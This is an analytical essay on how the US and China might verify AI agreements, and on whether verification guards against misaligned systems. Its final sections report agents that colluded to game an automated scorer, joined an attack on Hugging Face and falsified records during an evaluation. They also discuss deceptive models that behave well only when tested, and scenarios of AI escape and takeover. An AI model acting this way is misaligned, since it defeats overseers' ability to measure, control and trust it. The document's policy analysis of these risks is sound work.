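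Negotiators can also avoid the problem by restricting harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers of the 1920s could have limited armies and air forces without inspectors by banning all motor vehicles, though this would have hurt their economies. A ceiling on a country's total stock of AI chips would work the same way and do the same kind of economic harm.

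### Proposals from Chinese and Western scholars

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, published the paper by Shih and colleagues on verification between the United States and China. Its 12 authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sören Mindermann. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then compare verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

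They call the three approaches complementary, which is plausible given the problem of secrecy. People who oversee a laboratory can follow up on anything odd, but they also see the most secrets. Proofs and monitoring equipment expose less, but they don't let inspectors follow up on anything unexpected.

Shih and colleagues do not describe any mechanism as ready for use between the two governments, and their abstract neither rules any out nor ranks them by which could come first. They give some attention to research and development on verification that both sides can trust, as a preliminary step, and they expect that more capable systems may need more ambitious measures. Because they are researchers, not officials, their paper is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on how to frame the problem, but weak evidence of what Beijing or Washington would accept.

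In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, complains that American institutions write most of the standards by which American companies declare their models safe. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" also serve to protect chosen firms and give export controls "a respectable name". In Dong's account, Beijing therefore cannot separate this evaluation system from the companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that nobody outside China can check.

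Dong wants scientists from the United States, China, Europe and Singapore to build the means of checking while trust is still scarce, though governments tend to say that trust must come before cooperation. Third parties would run tests that others can repeat, and AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptographic proofs would let outsiders confirm these facts without seeing weights or data.

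The essay says Cold War arms control verification did not wait for trust. That is true of satellite monitoring, but the Soviet Union accepted inspectors on its territory only once relations had begun to improve. Dong's proposals mostly resemble satellite monitoring, since they rely on records and proofs and do not ask China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Dong concedes that politics would still affect where red lines are drawn and where test data come from, and says verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

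### An alert line without inspectors

Officials from the two countries met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, with little result. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says that Foreign Ministry bureaucrats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Talks in 2026 have moved faster. On 21 September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. American officials had announced the plan before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

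The governments did adopt the alert line. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

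On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

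Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement but gives no details of the guardrails. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

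Neither government has publicly said that it raised verification in these talks. Neither the published wording from September nor the reports of Bessent's remarks mention it. Officials may have discussed it in private, but specialists write as if the work has yet to begin. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to "prepare verification measures". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns over access and verification could derail the talks, and that the process will take at least one to two years and produce several layers of technical and political contact, but no single arms-control treaty.

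China also has no obvious body to receive or send inspectors. Asia Society lists eight ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in the subject, as well as technical networks, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. An American inspector would need a counterpart who could define a threshold and commit the Chinese government to it.

Neither of the two commitments from 2026 requires inspection of secret systems. The alert line needs no monitoring because each government decides what to report. Verifying the promise about military decisions would require inspectors to examine a rival's command systems to see whether a human had really made a decision. No government would allow that, so the promise depends on good faith.

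The alert line might still provide a weak test of honesty. Journalists, researchers or spies sometimes learn of an incident independently, and each government could then compare what it knows with what the other reported. If the line had existed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could have seen how quickly Washington used it. Exchanging testing methods is also a useful start, because two countries cannot check each other's test results before they agree on what the tests mean. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, adds that just knowing more about the other side's safety practices could reduce the pressure to race.

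### Trackers and export controls

The most promising technical methods depend on chips that report their own activity, and the two governments already distrust each other over such chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

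The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. American officials have a practical reason to want this. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that in July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, was struggling to check who holds exported chips and how they use them, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in 2027, but IAPS thinks even that would not be enough.

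A location check could support a treaty as well as an export ban, because both require knowing where chips are. But a treaty would give the information to both governments and restrain both, whereas the American proposals would give it to the United States so that it could deny chips to China. China has good reason to expect that a tracker installed for a treaty would also be used to enforce the export ban. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the export dispute lowers the level of monitoring that China can safely accept.

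The dispute is getting worse. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the rule as a test of the détente.

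In October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. These restrictions could hinder verification. If the two countries set up a jointly verified data centre in Singapore, for example, a Chinese developer might need an export licence to send its model there for testing. The governments could write an exemption, but they would have to agree on the data centre first.

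*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps and other equipment control what information moves through a computing cluster, so neither side has to trust the chips inside. This would remove suspicion about hidden functions in American processors, but both countries would still have to trust the taps and admit the people who install them.

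### The case for trade pressure

Simon Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to restrict trade with China until it agrees to a slowdown that binds both countries. This threat could change how much China wants to race, which inspections cannot do. In the earlier example, a state values an open race at 3.5 and joint restraint at 3. A trade penalty that lowered the value of racing by more than 0.5 would reverse that preference, provided the state expected the penalty to last as long as the race.

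According to ChinaFile, critics of talks with China say that Beijing has a long record of deceiving others on arms control and will use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. These critics object to engagement in general, but trade pressure might make the problem worse, because Beijing could reasonably ask for chips in return once trade is part of the talks. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by limiting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

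A threat could also disrupt the talks it is supposed to advance. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September discussion took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations. Negotiators can therefore easily link AI to tariffs, but a breakdown over trade could also end the AI dialogue.

Pressure is more likely to change a state's conduct than to make it accept inspection. Under sanctions, Iraq suspended its weapons programmes while planning to resume them once the sanctions ended, and it still kept inspectors out of the sites that mattered most to the regime. China would face a much milder threat than Saddam Hussein did, and nobody would be trying to overthrow its government. But a state that agrees to a limit under threat has a stronger motive to cheat than one that wants the limit, so its rival needs better detection. The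 threatened state also has less reason to believe that its rival will use inspections only to check compliance. Coercion could therefore get the two countries to negotiate but make it harder for them to agree on access for inspectors.

The plan also requires an American government that wants a deal. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Verification could address that doubt, but it would not address Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, which he said in September came from wanting to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two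 countries to address its security risks together.

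## Why the documents keep returning to verification

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed inspecting the other's AI projects, yet scientists from both countries have included some form of verification in most of their joint texts. There are at least five possible reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What the texts should show if it is right |
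|---|---|
| Other commitments depend on verification | Requests for it wherever the authors want limits on states, and few elsewhere |
| Rivals can research it together at little risk | Verification next to other low-risk topics, in texts that both sides helped to write |
| The same people work on the documents | The same request whenever the same people sign |
| The authors may discuss only technical research | Treaties mentioned only as a use for some technology |
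| Research puts off the commitment itself | Research requested in place of limits, without dates |

More than one can be right, because the reason someone raises a topic may differ from the reason nobody removes it.

### Limits that need checking

The Venice signatories said that verification lets rival states make agreements, and the order of events supports their explanation. The Venice meeting took place six months after the Beijing meeting and was meant to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. People asked how to enforce five prohibitions they had just written would probably arrive at verification without outside pressure.

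But the need for checking does not by itself explain which documents ask for verification. The Beijing statement, the London statement and the *Statement on Superintelligence* all called for limits but did not ask for a way to verify them. The first Singapore report proposed no limits on states, yet it mentioned international compliance.

The need for enforcement accounts well for Venice and for the word "verifiable" in the Shanghai statement, but it does not predict which other documents will raise verification. Perhaps short public appeals omit it because the people who write them take it for granted. That would save the explanation but make it hard to test, since both including and omitting a request for verification would count in its favour.

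### Work that rivals can share

Both Singapore reports describe some safety research as an "area of mutual interest", which competitors can share without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. For this they cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which examines where cooperation would be least dangerous. The paper covers four areas of research in which cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates. It assesses whether joint work in each might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm. The ratings are the authors' judgements, supported by technical details and historical precedents.

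| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

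Verification suits joint research because it mostly confirms what a party has already claimed. Checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset reveals less than finding out what the dataset was. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool it helped to build. Such sharing has precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations and were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

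Bucknall and colleagues have reservations, though, mainly about the kind of verification a treaty would need. Designing checks for AI chips could require deep knowledge of a rival's hardware. Inspectors in a data centre could learn which equipment it contains and where the weaknesses are. A partner could also plant a "verification backdoor" in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce this danger by developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Their category also includes watermarks for AI-generated images and mathematical proofs about software, which raise few of these worries, so a low average for the whole category is weak evidence about the monitoring of computing.

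"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits of each area to later work. It rates shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting AI incidents, as safer than verification. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the ratings reflect the views of researchers on one side. Chinese regulators, who summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, might well rate that risk as more than "minimal to moderate".

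The 2026 Singapore report fits the explanation fairly well. Singapore AISI applies the "mutual interest" label to hardware that could verify agreements across borders, and also to risk thresholds, incident reporting, standards for AI agents and the safety of models with public weights. The Beijing meeting does not fit, because the Chinese and Western scientists there asked for research on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier to share. Low risk probably helps rivals agree on a proposal, but it doesn't explain why anyone proposes verification rather than something even less risky.

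### The same names

According to the lists on the IDAIS website, 58 people signed at least one of the four statements from 2023 to 2025, and 28 of them signed two or more. Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum signed all four. Ya-Qin Zhang did too if the longer Venice list in FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* is correct.

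About 20 of the people named in the 2025 edition of the Singapore report have signed an IDAIS statement, as have 17 of those named in the 2026 edition, including eight of the 14 members of its steering committee. Several people who organised, drafted or signed these texts also do research on verification.

| Person | Part in the documents | Research on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Saad Siddiqui, Safe AI Forum | On the staff that runs IDAIS; signed in Venice and Shanghai; contributed to both Singapore reports | Joint first author of the paper on cooperation between rivals |
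| Conor McGurk, Safe AI Forum | Managing director of the forum when he signed in Venice | Co-author of the same paper |
| Robert Trager, Oxford | Signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai; contributed to the 2025 Singapore report; his institute co-hosted London | Co-author of the same paper; helped to lead the Oxford report on verifying agreements |
| Sören Mindermann, Cambridge | Writing coordinator in Singapore in 2025, a lead writer in 2026 | Co-author of the same paper and of the 2026 paper on US-China verification |
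| Yoshua Bengio, Mila | Signed every IDAIS statement; on both Singapore committees | Co-author of the same paper; contributor to the 2020 report on verifiable claims |
| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | Signed in Shanghai; on the 2026 Singapore committee | Contributor to the 2020 report |

The people and institutions involved are also closely linked. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a writing coordinator for the 2026 report, is an affiliate of the Oxford institute that Trager co-directs, according to the biographies in Velasco, Martinet and colleagues' *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). Baker and colleagues thank two co-authors of Bucknall's paper, Ben Harack for his "generous feedback" and Casey Mahoney for comments or discussion.

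Bucknall and colleagues included verification among their four areas partly because the Venice meeting had recommended it, and four of them (Siddiqui, McGurk, Trager and Bengio) had signed the Venice statement. Their paper therefore gives the Venice recommendation little independent support. The Singapore reports then cited the paper when they listed verification among the areas of mutual interest.

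Shared membership does not by itself explain why the documents keep returning to verification. Of the 24 people who signed in Beijing, 15 signed again in Venice, or 17 by FAR.AI's list. Most of the Beijing group therefore signed a request for verification research in Venice, six months after signing a statement without one.

The agenda had changed, and more of the organisers' staff signed. Heide was the only Safe AI Forum staff member to sign in Beijing, but four signed in Venice, including Siddiqui and McGurk. Seven months later those two published the paper with Bucknall. A reasonable guess is that specialists among the organisers had more to do with the request than the famous scientists at the top of the list, but the signatures don't show who wrote which paragraph.

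The London statement counts against even this narrower version, because it left out verification although its organisers knew the subject just as well. The organisers' influence seems to depend on the theme the hosts have chosen.

The Singaporean government does not appear to be the source of the interest in verifying AI agreements. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority explain the 2025 report to an international audience. They mention verification only as a check that a system meets its specification, and focus on what the research agenda could do for Southeast Asia. They may have avoided treaties out of diplomatic caution, but nothing in their account suggests that Singapore pressed for a way to check whether the great powers comply with agreements.

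### Treaties in a technical report

Both Singapore reports exclude research on AI policy, so contributors who care about treaties can bring them in only as a possible use for some technology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions international agreements in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about functions built into chips. The equivalent passages in the 2026 edition concern chips and cloud computing.

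The references show the effect of the rule. In those passages the 2026 document cites Baker and colleagues, three of whose six layers of verification rely on people, but its text on cross-border compliance covers only the technical side of that work. A reader who knew the subject only from the Singapore document would think that verifying a treaty was a chip design problem.

The rule also explains why verification gets so little space, with one sentence in 2025 and a few in 2026. That would be strange if the contributors regarded compliance between states as the foundation of everything else, but it is much less strange in a report about how to make AI systems trustworthy. Verification is also less prominent in the 2026 summary than it first appears. Singapore AISI lists hardware that lets "companies or even state actors" prove they are keeping commitments as the last of five directions that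 cut across all seven policy areas. Such hardware appears in none of the seven areas' own lists of priorities, though it seems to have little relevance to at least one of them, mental health.

The literature may explain the change between the editions. Baker and colleagues published their paper about two months after the first edition appeared, so the 2026 writers had more to cite, and they rely on that paper and on the Oxford report. Some of them also knew the authors well. Scope cannot explain the change, because the exclusion was the same in both editions. Nor does it explain Venice, where the signatories freely discussed institutions, audits and access to markets.

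### Research as a way to wait

A request for research is uncontroversial and commits governments to little. A government that did not want limits on AI could welcome it and say that commitments must wait until the methods are ready. The Venice passage on verification, which is tentative and sets no dates, would suit such a government. On this reading, the scientists retreated from the prohibitions they had written in Beijing to a research programme that everyone could accept.

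The signatories of the Venice statement probably did not call for verification research as a way to put off action, because their other two proposals, on emergencies and safety cases, did not wait for that research. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set governments a deadline and asked for no research.

The Singapore reports ask only for research, but the 2026 report makes a point of saying that research would not be enough. It says scientific progress may not even be "the main bottleneck" to managing risk. It adds that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives had failed to prevent them. These statements make it unlikely that the contributors called for research to protect governments from having to act.

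A simpler possible motive is research funding. Scientists cannot commit a state to anything, but they can do research and know how to seek funding for it. Some of the Venice signatories already worked on the subject they wanted international funds to support. This gives them an interest in the request but does not make it insincere, since people often choose a field because they think it is important.

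Calls for better verification methods could still delay limits on AI, whatever the authors intended. That depends on what governments do with the texts. It would be a bad sign if officials cited the need for better methods as their reason for refusing a limit that existing methods could already check, such as a register of new AI chips.

### What the drafts would show

The need to enforce limits best explains why verification became a priority in Venice, and the ban on policy research best explains the form it took in Singapore and how much space it received. The overlap of people explains the shared vocabulary, the citations and probably some of the growth in 2026, but not the original request. Low risk is a secondary factor, and deliberate delay has the least evidence behind it. The choice of theme for each meeting may matter as much as any of these.

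Drafting records could test this ordering. For Beijing and London, they would show whether someone proposed verification research and others struck it out, or whether nobody raised it. An objection from one country's participants would suggest that it was left out for political reasons, while no mention at all would suggest that the agenda was the reason. For Venice, the first outline of the third pillar, and who wrote it, would show whether the idea came from the organisers or from the discussion.

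The Singapore Consensus would be the easiest case to study because its drafting process left a record. In 2025 a planning committee circulated a consultation draft, participants commented, and the writers revised the text over several rounds. If the sentence on international agreements was already in the consultation draft, it came from a small group whose names are public, whereas a later addition would have come at a participant's request. If the revisions shortened a longer passage, that would show that the scope rule affected the text.

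Interviews could show what participants thought they were agreeing to, and whether Chinese and Western signatories gave the same reasons. They would be less reliable on motives, because few people will admit wanting to postpone a treaty or fund their own field. The most useful interviewees might be people who attended but did not sign.

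## Whether verification protects against misaligned systems

An inspector who counts chips and reads training records learns what governments and companies have done, but not whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

1. Verifying an agreement shows that the parties keep a rule.
2. A misaligned system can arise while every party keeps the rule.
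3. So a clean inspection does not show that nobody has built a misaligned system.
4. So verification protects states from their rivals, not people from AI systems.

The usual definitions support the first premise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names misaligned AI as a danger, but defines verification as detecting non-compliance. Baker and colleagues list losing control of AI among the shared risks that could push rivals to cooperate, but they justify verification by each state's fear that it would be holding back alone. Both papers treat misalignment as a reason to want an agreement, and verification as a way to detect parties that break it.

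The second premise holds for some rules and not for others. A cap of 10²⁶ operations permits a model that lies to its developers if the model stays under the cap. A rule that no system may deceive its regulators prohibits the same model, so it cannot arise while every party complies. It can still arise while every party appears to comply, but only if the tests fail to detect it.

The sceptic's argument fails at its last step, because a check that cannot rule out a danger may still make it less likely. Police who enforce speed limits don't inspect brakes, yet brake failures kill fewer people on slower roads. For the argument to work, the sceptic must also claim that following the rules hardly changes the chance of a misaligned system. Supporters of verified agreements reject this claim. They argue that slower development leaves more time for safety work, that a strict enough rule stops anyone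 from building the dangerous system, and that some rules apply to the systems themselves.

### More time for safety work

If developers skimp on safety because they fear being overtaken, easing the competition makes a misaligned system less likely, even if no inspector ever examines a model. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, relies on this reasoning. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the extra time as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, under a deal that both sides can verify. The economy would still roughly double every year.

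Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent with almost no effort. In his intermediate plans, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, or a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and his best plan includes heavy investment in safety as well as time, so the gap does not measure what verification alone would achieve. But someone who accepts these estimates could value a verified agreement highly without believing that inspectors could recognise a misaligned model.

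Extra time helps only if safety research slows down less than other AI research. Suppose alignment needs eight more years of work and racing developers would build a dangerous system in four, when the alignment work would be half done. Halving the pace of other AI research by limiting chips and experiments would give alignment researchers the eight years they need. But if those limits also halve the pace of alignment research, the work will still be only half done when the dangerous system is built.

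One reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* similarly summarised the plan as slowing AI only as far as this lets alignment research pull ahead, because the treaty is expected to fall apart eventually. Another objected that limits on giant data centres would not prevent researchers from publishing an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. A third replied that the plan includes serious attempts to slow the search for better algorithms. If those attempts failed, inspectors could still confirm that every data centre was within its limits while the decade of delay shrank.

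### Stopping before the system exists

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from misaligned AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It differs from most proposals in that its main reason for a halt is fear of misalignment rather than of rivals. MIRI considers a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover.

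MIRI argues that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". A Verifier therefore could not enforce a rule that allowed only aligned superintelligence. It could enforce a ban on training very large systems, because training takes chips and inspectors can find chips. The treaty restricts training, which inspectors can check, instead of requiring that systems be aligned.

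MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²². A joint technical body could pause a run if it found something alarming. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. People could go on using models that already exist.

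If no model below 10²⁴ operations can be dangerous, the sceptic's second premise is false under this treaty. But MIRI admits that nobody knows where the danger begins, and the limit would also weaken with time. By its figures, the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. At the sixfold rate that Epoch AI reports, this would take about two and a half years. A single invention can speed this up further. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved as much computing as about two years of progress.

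MIRI therefore wants to ban research that would make training much more efficient. Governments cannot verify such a ban by counting chips, so they would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

Timing is a further difficulty. MIRI wants AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of models as well as training, and that takes more invasive checks. MIRI says they would also need these controls once AI can do much of the work of AI research. Such systems may be close, judging by the speed-up that outside evaluators found at Anthropic.

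*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a crude last resort for states that distrust each other's chip monitoring. They could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors could check this without knowing anything about the models, but everyone would also lose the use of today's AI. Because the chips would still exist, a state that abandoned the agreement could restart them quickly. MIRI estimates that if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

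### Rules about what systems do

The sceptic's argument applies less well to the scientists' red lines than to a compute cap. In the Venice text, IDAIS asks developers to show their governments that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines, several of which concern what an AI system does on its own. The Shanghai signatories asked for verifiable red lines because they saw evidence that some systems already deceive people. According to Tsinghua IIIS's summary, the London statement mentions loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

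In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even with secure tests. They see the same weakness in safety cases, because an inspector may be able to confirm that a developer has followed its safety case, but someone still has to make sure the case itself is good.

In a safety case, a developer may argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would contain the system if it tried to cause one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Inspection works best for the argument from controls, because if the weights never leave a few guarded data centres, inspectors can check that the required filters and monitors run on every copy.

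The argument for controls is that they would prevent even a misaligned system from doing serious damage. An inspector who confirms that the controls are running is verifying compliance, and this protects people directly against the system, contrary to the sceptic's conclusion that it cannot. The protection lasts only as long as the controls are stronger than the system.

Negotiators could also tie a rule about systems to a rule about conduct. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable levels of ability, such as autonomous replication, that would trigger a fixed response, such as a halt. Testers would have to detect the ability, and inspectors would then check that the developer had stopped. An ability that the tests missed would not trigger the response.

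### Two developers and a test

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of verification combine. Suppose each of two developers has a 30 per cent chance of causing a misalignment disaster if they race and a 10 per cent chance if they do not. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, if they race, and 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, if they do not. If they do not race and a verified test also catches half of the failures in time, each developer's risk falls to 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one disaster falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent.

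| | No test | Test that catches half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 51% | 28% |
| Developers hold back | 19% | 10% |

Compliance verification works down the columns, by making it safe for each developer to hold back, while system verification works across the rows. Starting from a race without tests, restraint removes 32 percentage points and the test then removes about 9 more. If the test comes first, it removes 23 and restraint then removes 18. The share of the benefit due to each kind of verification therefore depends on which is counted first, and a sceptic who attributes nearly all of it to restraint has counted restraint first.

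The result depends most on how much racing adds to the danger. If careful developers each still had a 27 per cent chance of causing disaster, because alignment is hard at any speed, restraint would lower the total risk only from 51 to 47 per cent. The sceptic would then be nearly right about compliance verification, but a verified halt would still lower the risk. If there were a 10 per cent chance that someone ran a secret project during the halt, with the full racing risk of 30 per cent, the chance of disaster would be 3 per cent while the halt lasted. Afterwards the risk would return to 47 per cent unless researchers had used the time to learn how to build safer systems.

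The calculation also assumes that verification causes all of the restraint. If the developers would have held back anyway, inspection does not reduce the risk. If inspection gives them only an even chance of reaching an agreement, the expected risk without a test is 35 per cent, halfway between 51 and 19. The figures for the test assume that a developer whose model fails will fix or scrap it.

Finally, this example assumes that the developers' failures are independent. If both used the same methods and had the same hidden flaw, they would fail together or not at all, and the three chances of disaster would be 30, 10 and 5 per cent. These chances are lower, but each disaster would involve both developers' systems, and nobody would have a sound system to help contain the damage.

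### Hard cases

The strongest example for sceptics of verification is a deceptive model trained under a compute cap that everyone respects. Inspectors confirm the number of operations, but the model recognises the developer's tests and behaves well during them. The likelihood of this depends on the cap. It could plausibly happen at 10²⁶ operations, since some frontier models now take less than that. Under a cap of 10²⁴, a deceptive model would have fewer abilities to misuse, at least until algorithms improved.

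The sceptic's case is even stronger when a developer has no rival. There is then no race for inspection between states to calm, and all the remaining danger comes from the system. Scher and Thiergart accept part of this. They say that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and strong security, the government could control frontier AI through domestic rules without fearing that others would build it elsewhere, at least in the short term. In the example, a single careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and only a test or better safety work can lower it.

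But a sole developer may still frighten other states. Scher and Thiergart imagine an American company in 2026 whose system can do almost all remote work, when the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless development slows, and the two governments agree that China may verify the slowdown, mostly by monitoring American chips. Inspection in this scenario could prevent a nuclear war, which is reason enough to want it. The company might also use the slower pace to make its system safer, but the arrangement would give the Chinese inspectors no way to check whether it had.

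Cooperation can weaken verification if two states rely on the same flawed test. Suppose two careful developers each build a model with a 10 per cent risk of failure, and American and Chinese laboratories each test both models. If the laboratories use different tests that each catch half the failures independently, a quarter of the failures get past both. Each model's risk falls to 2.5 per cent, and the total risk to about 5 per cent. If both laboratories use one agreed test, the second catches only the failures the first has already caught, and the total risk stays at about 10 per cent.

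Two governments would still have good reasons to agree on one test, since both would see the same results and have less room to argue about a model's score. A sensible compromise would be to use an agreed test for the treaty's pass mark and let each side add its own tests, which the other does not see in advance. Disagreements between the results would be a source of disputes, but also useful evidence about the agreed test.

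Chip monitoring could help most directly against a system that obtains computing power on its own. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which a frontier model escapes its security measures, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Governments delete every copy. The United States and China, each still afraid that the other will race ahead, then agree on verified limits to training. The monitoring in this scenario comes after the escape and mainly restrains the two countries.

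The same monitoring might also reveal an AI system's escape. An audit that compares the work a cluster has done with its declared jobs would flag an unexplained job whether a spy, a dishonest employee or an AI system had started it. Inspectors would not need to know why the system started the job or judge whether it was misaligned. Equipment that governments installed to check on each other would then also protect them from an AI system that none of them controlled.

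This works only where someone is watching and the job looks suspicious. A system that rented servers as an ordinary customer would look like one in the logs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) therefore hypothesizes that finding a rogue AI requires monitoring its outputs, infrastructure spending and deployment setting at the same time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that some models run on one or two chips, while the most capable may need much more hardware. Monitoring large clusters is therefore more likely to reveal an escaped frontier model than a small one.

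### Agents that interfered with their own test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many cooperated on making the automated scorer accept successes they had not earned. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

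Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary that agents changed some other logs, but that the investigators saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts.

The incident supports the sceptic's second premise. Had an agreement obliged OpenAI to test its models for hacking ability, the company would have been complying when the trouble began. A log of chip activity would probably have shown a declared evaluation on declared hardware. The incident also shows that a system can interfere with the measurement that a rule about systems would depend on. An inspector who received only the final scores might have overestimated the models' ability at the task.

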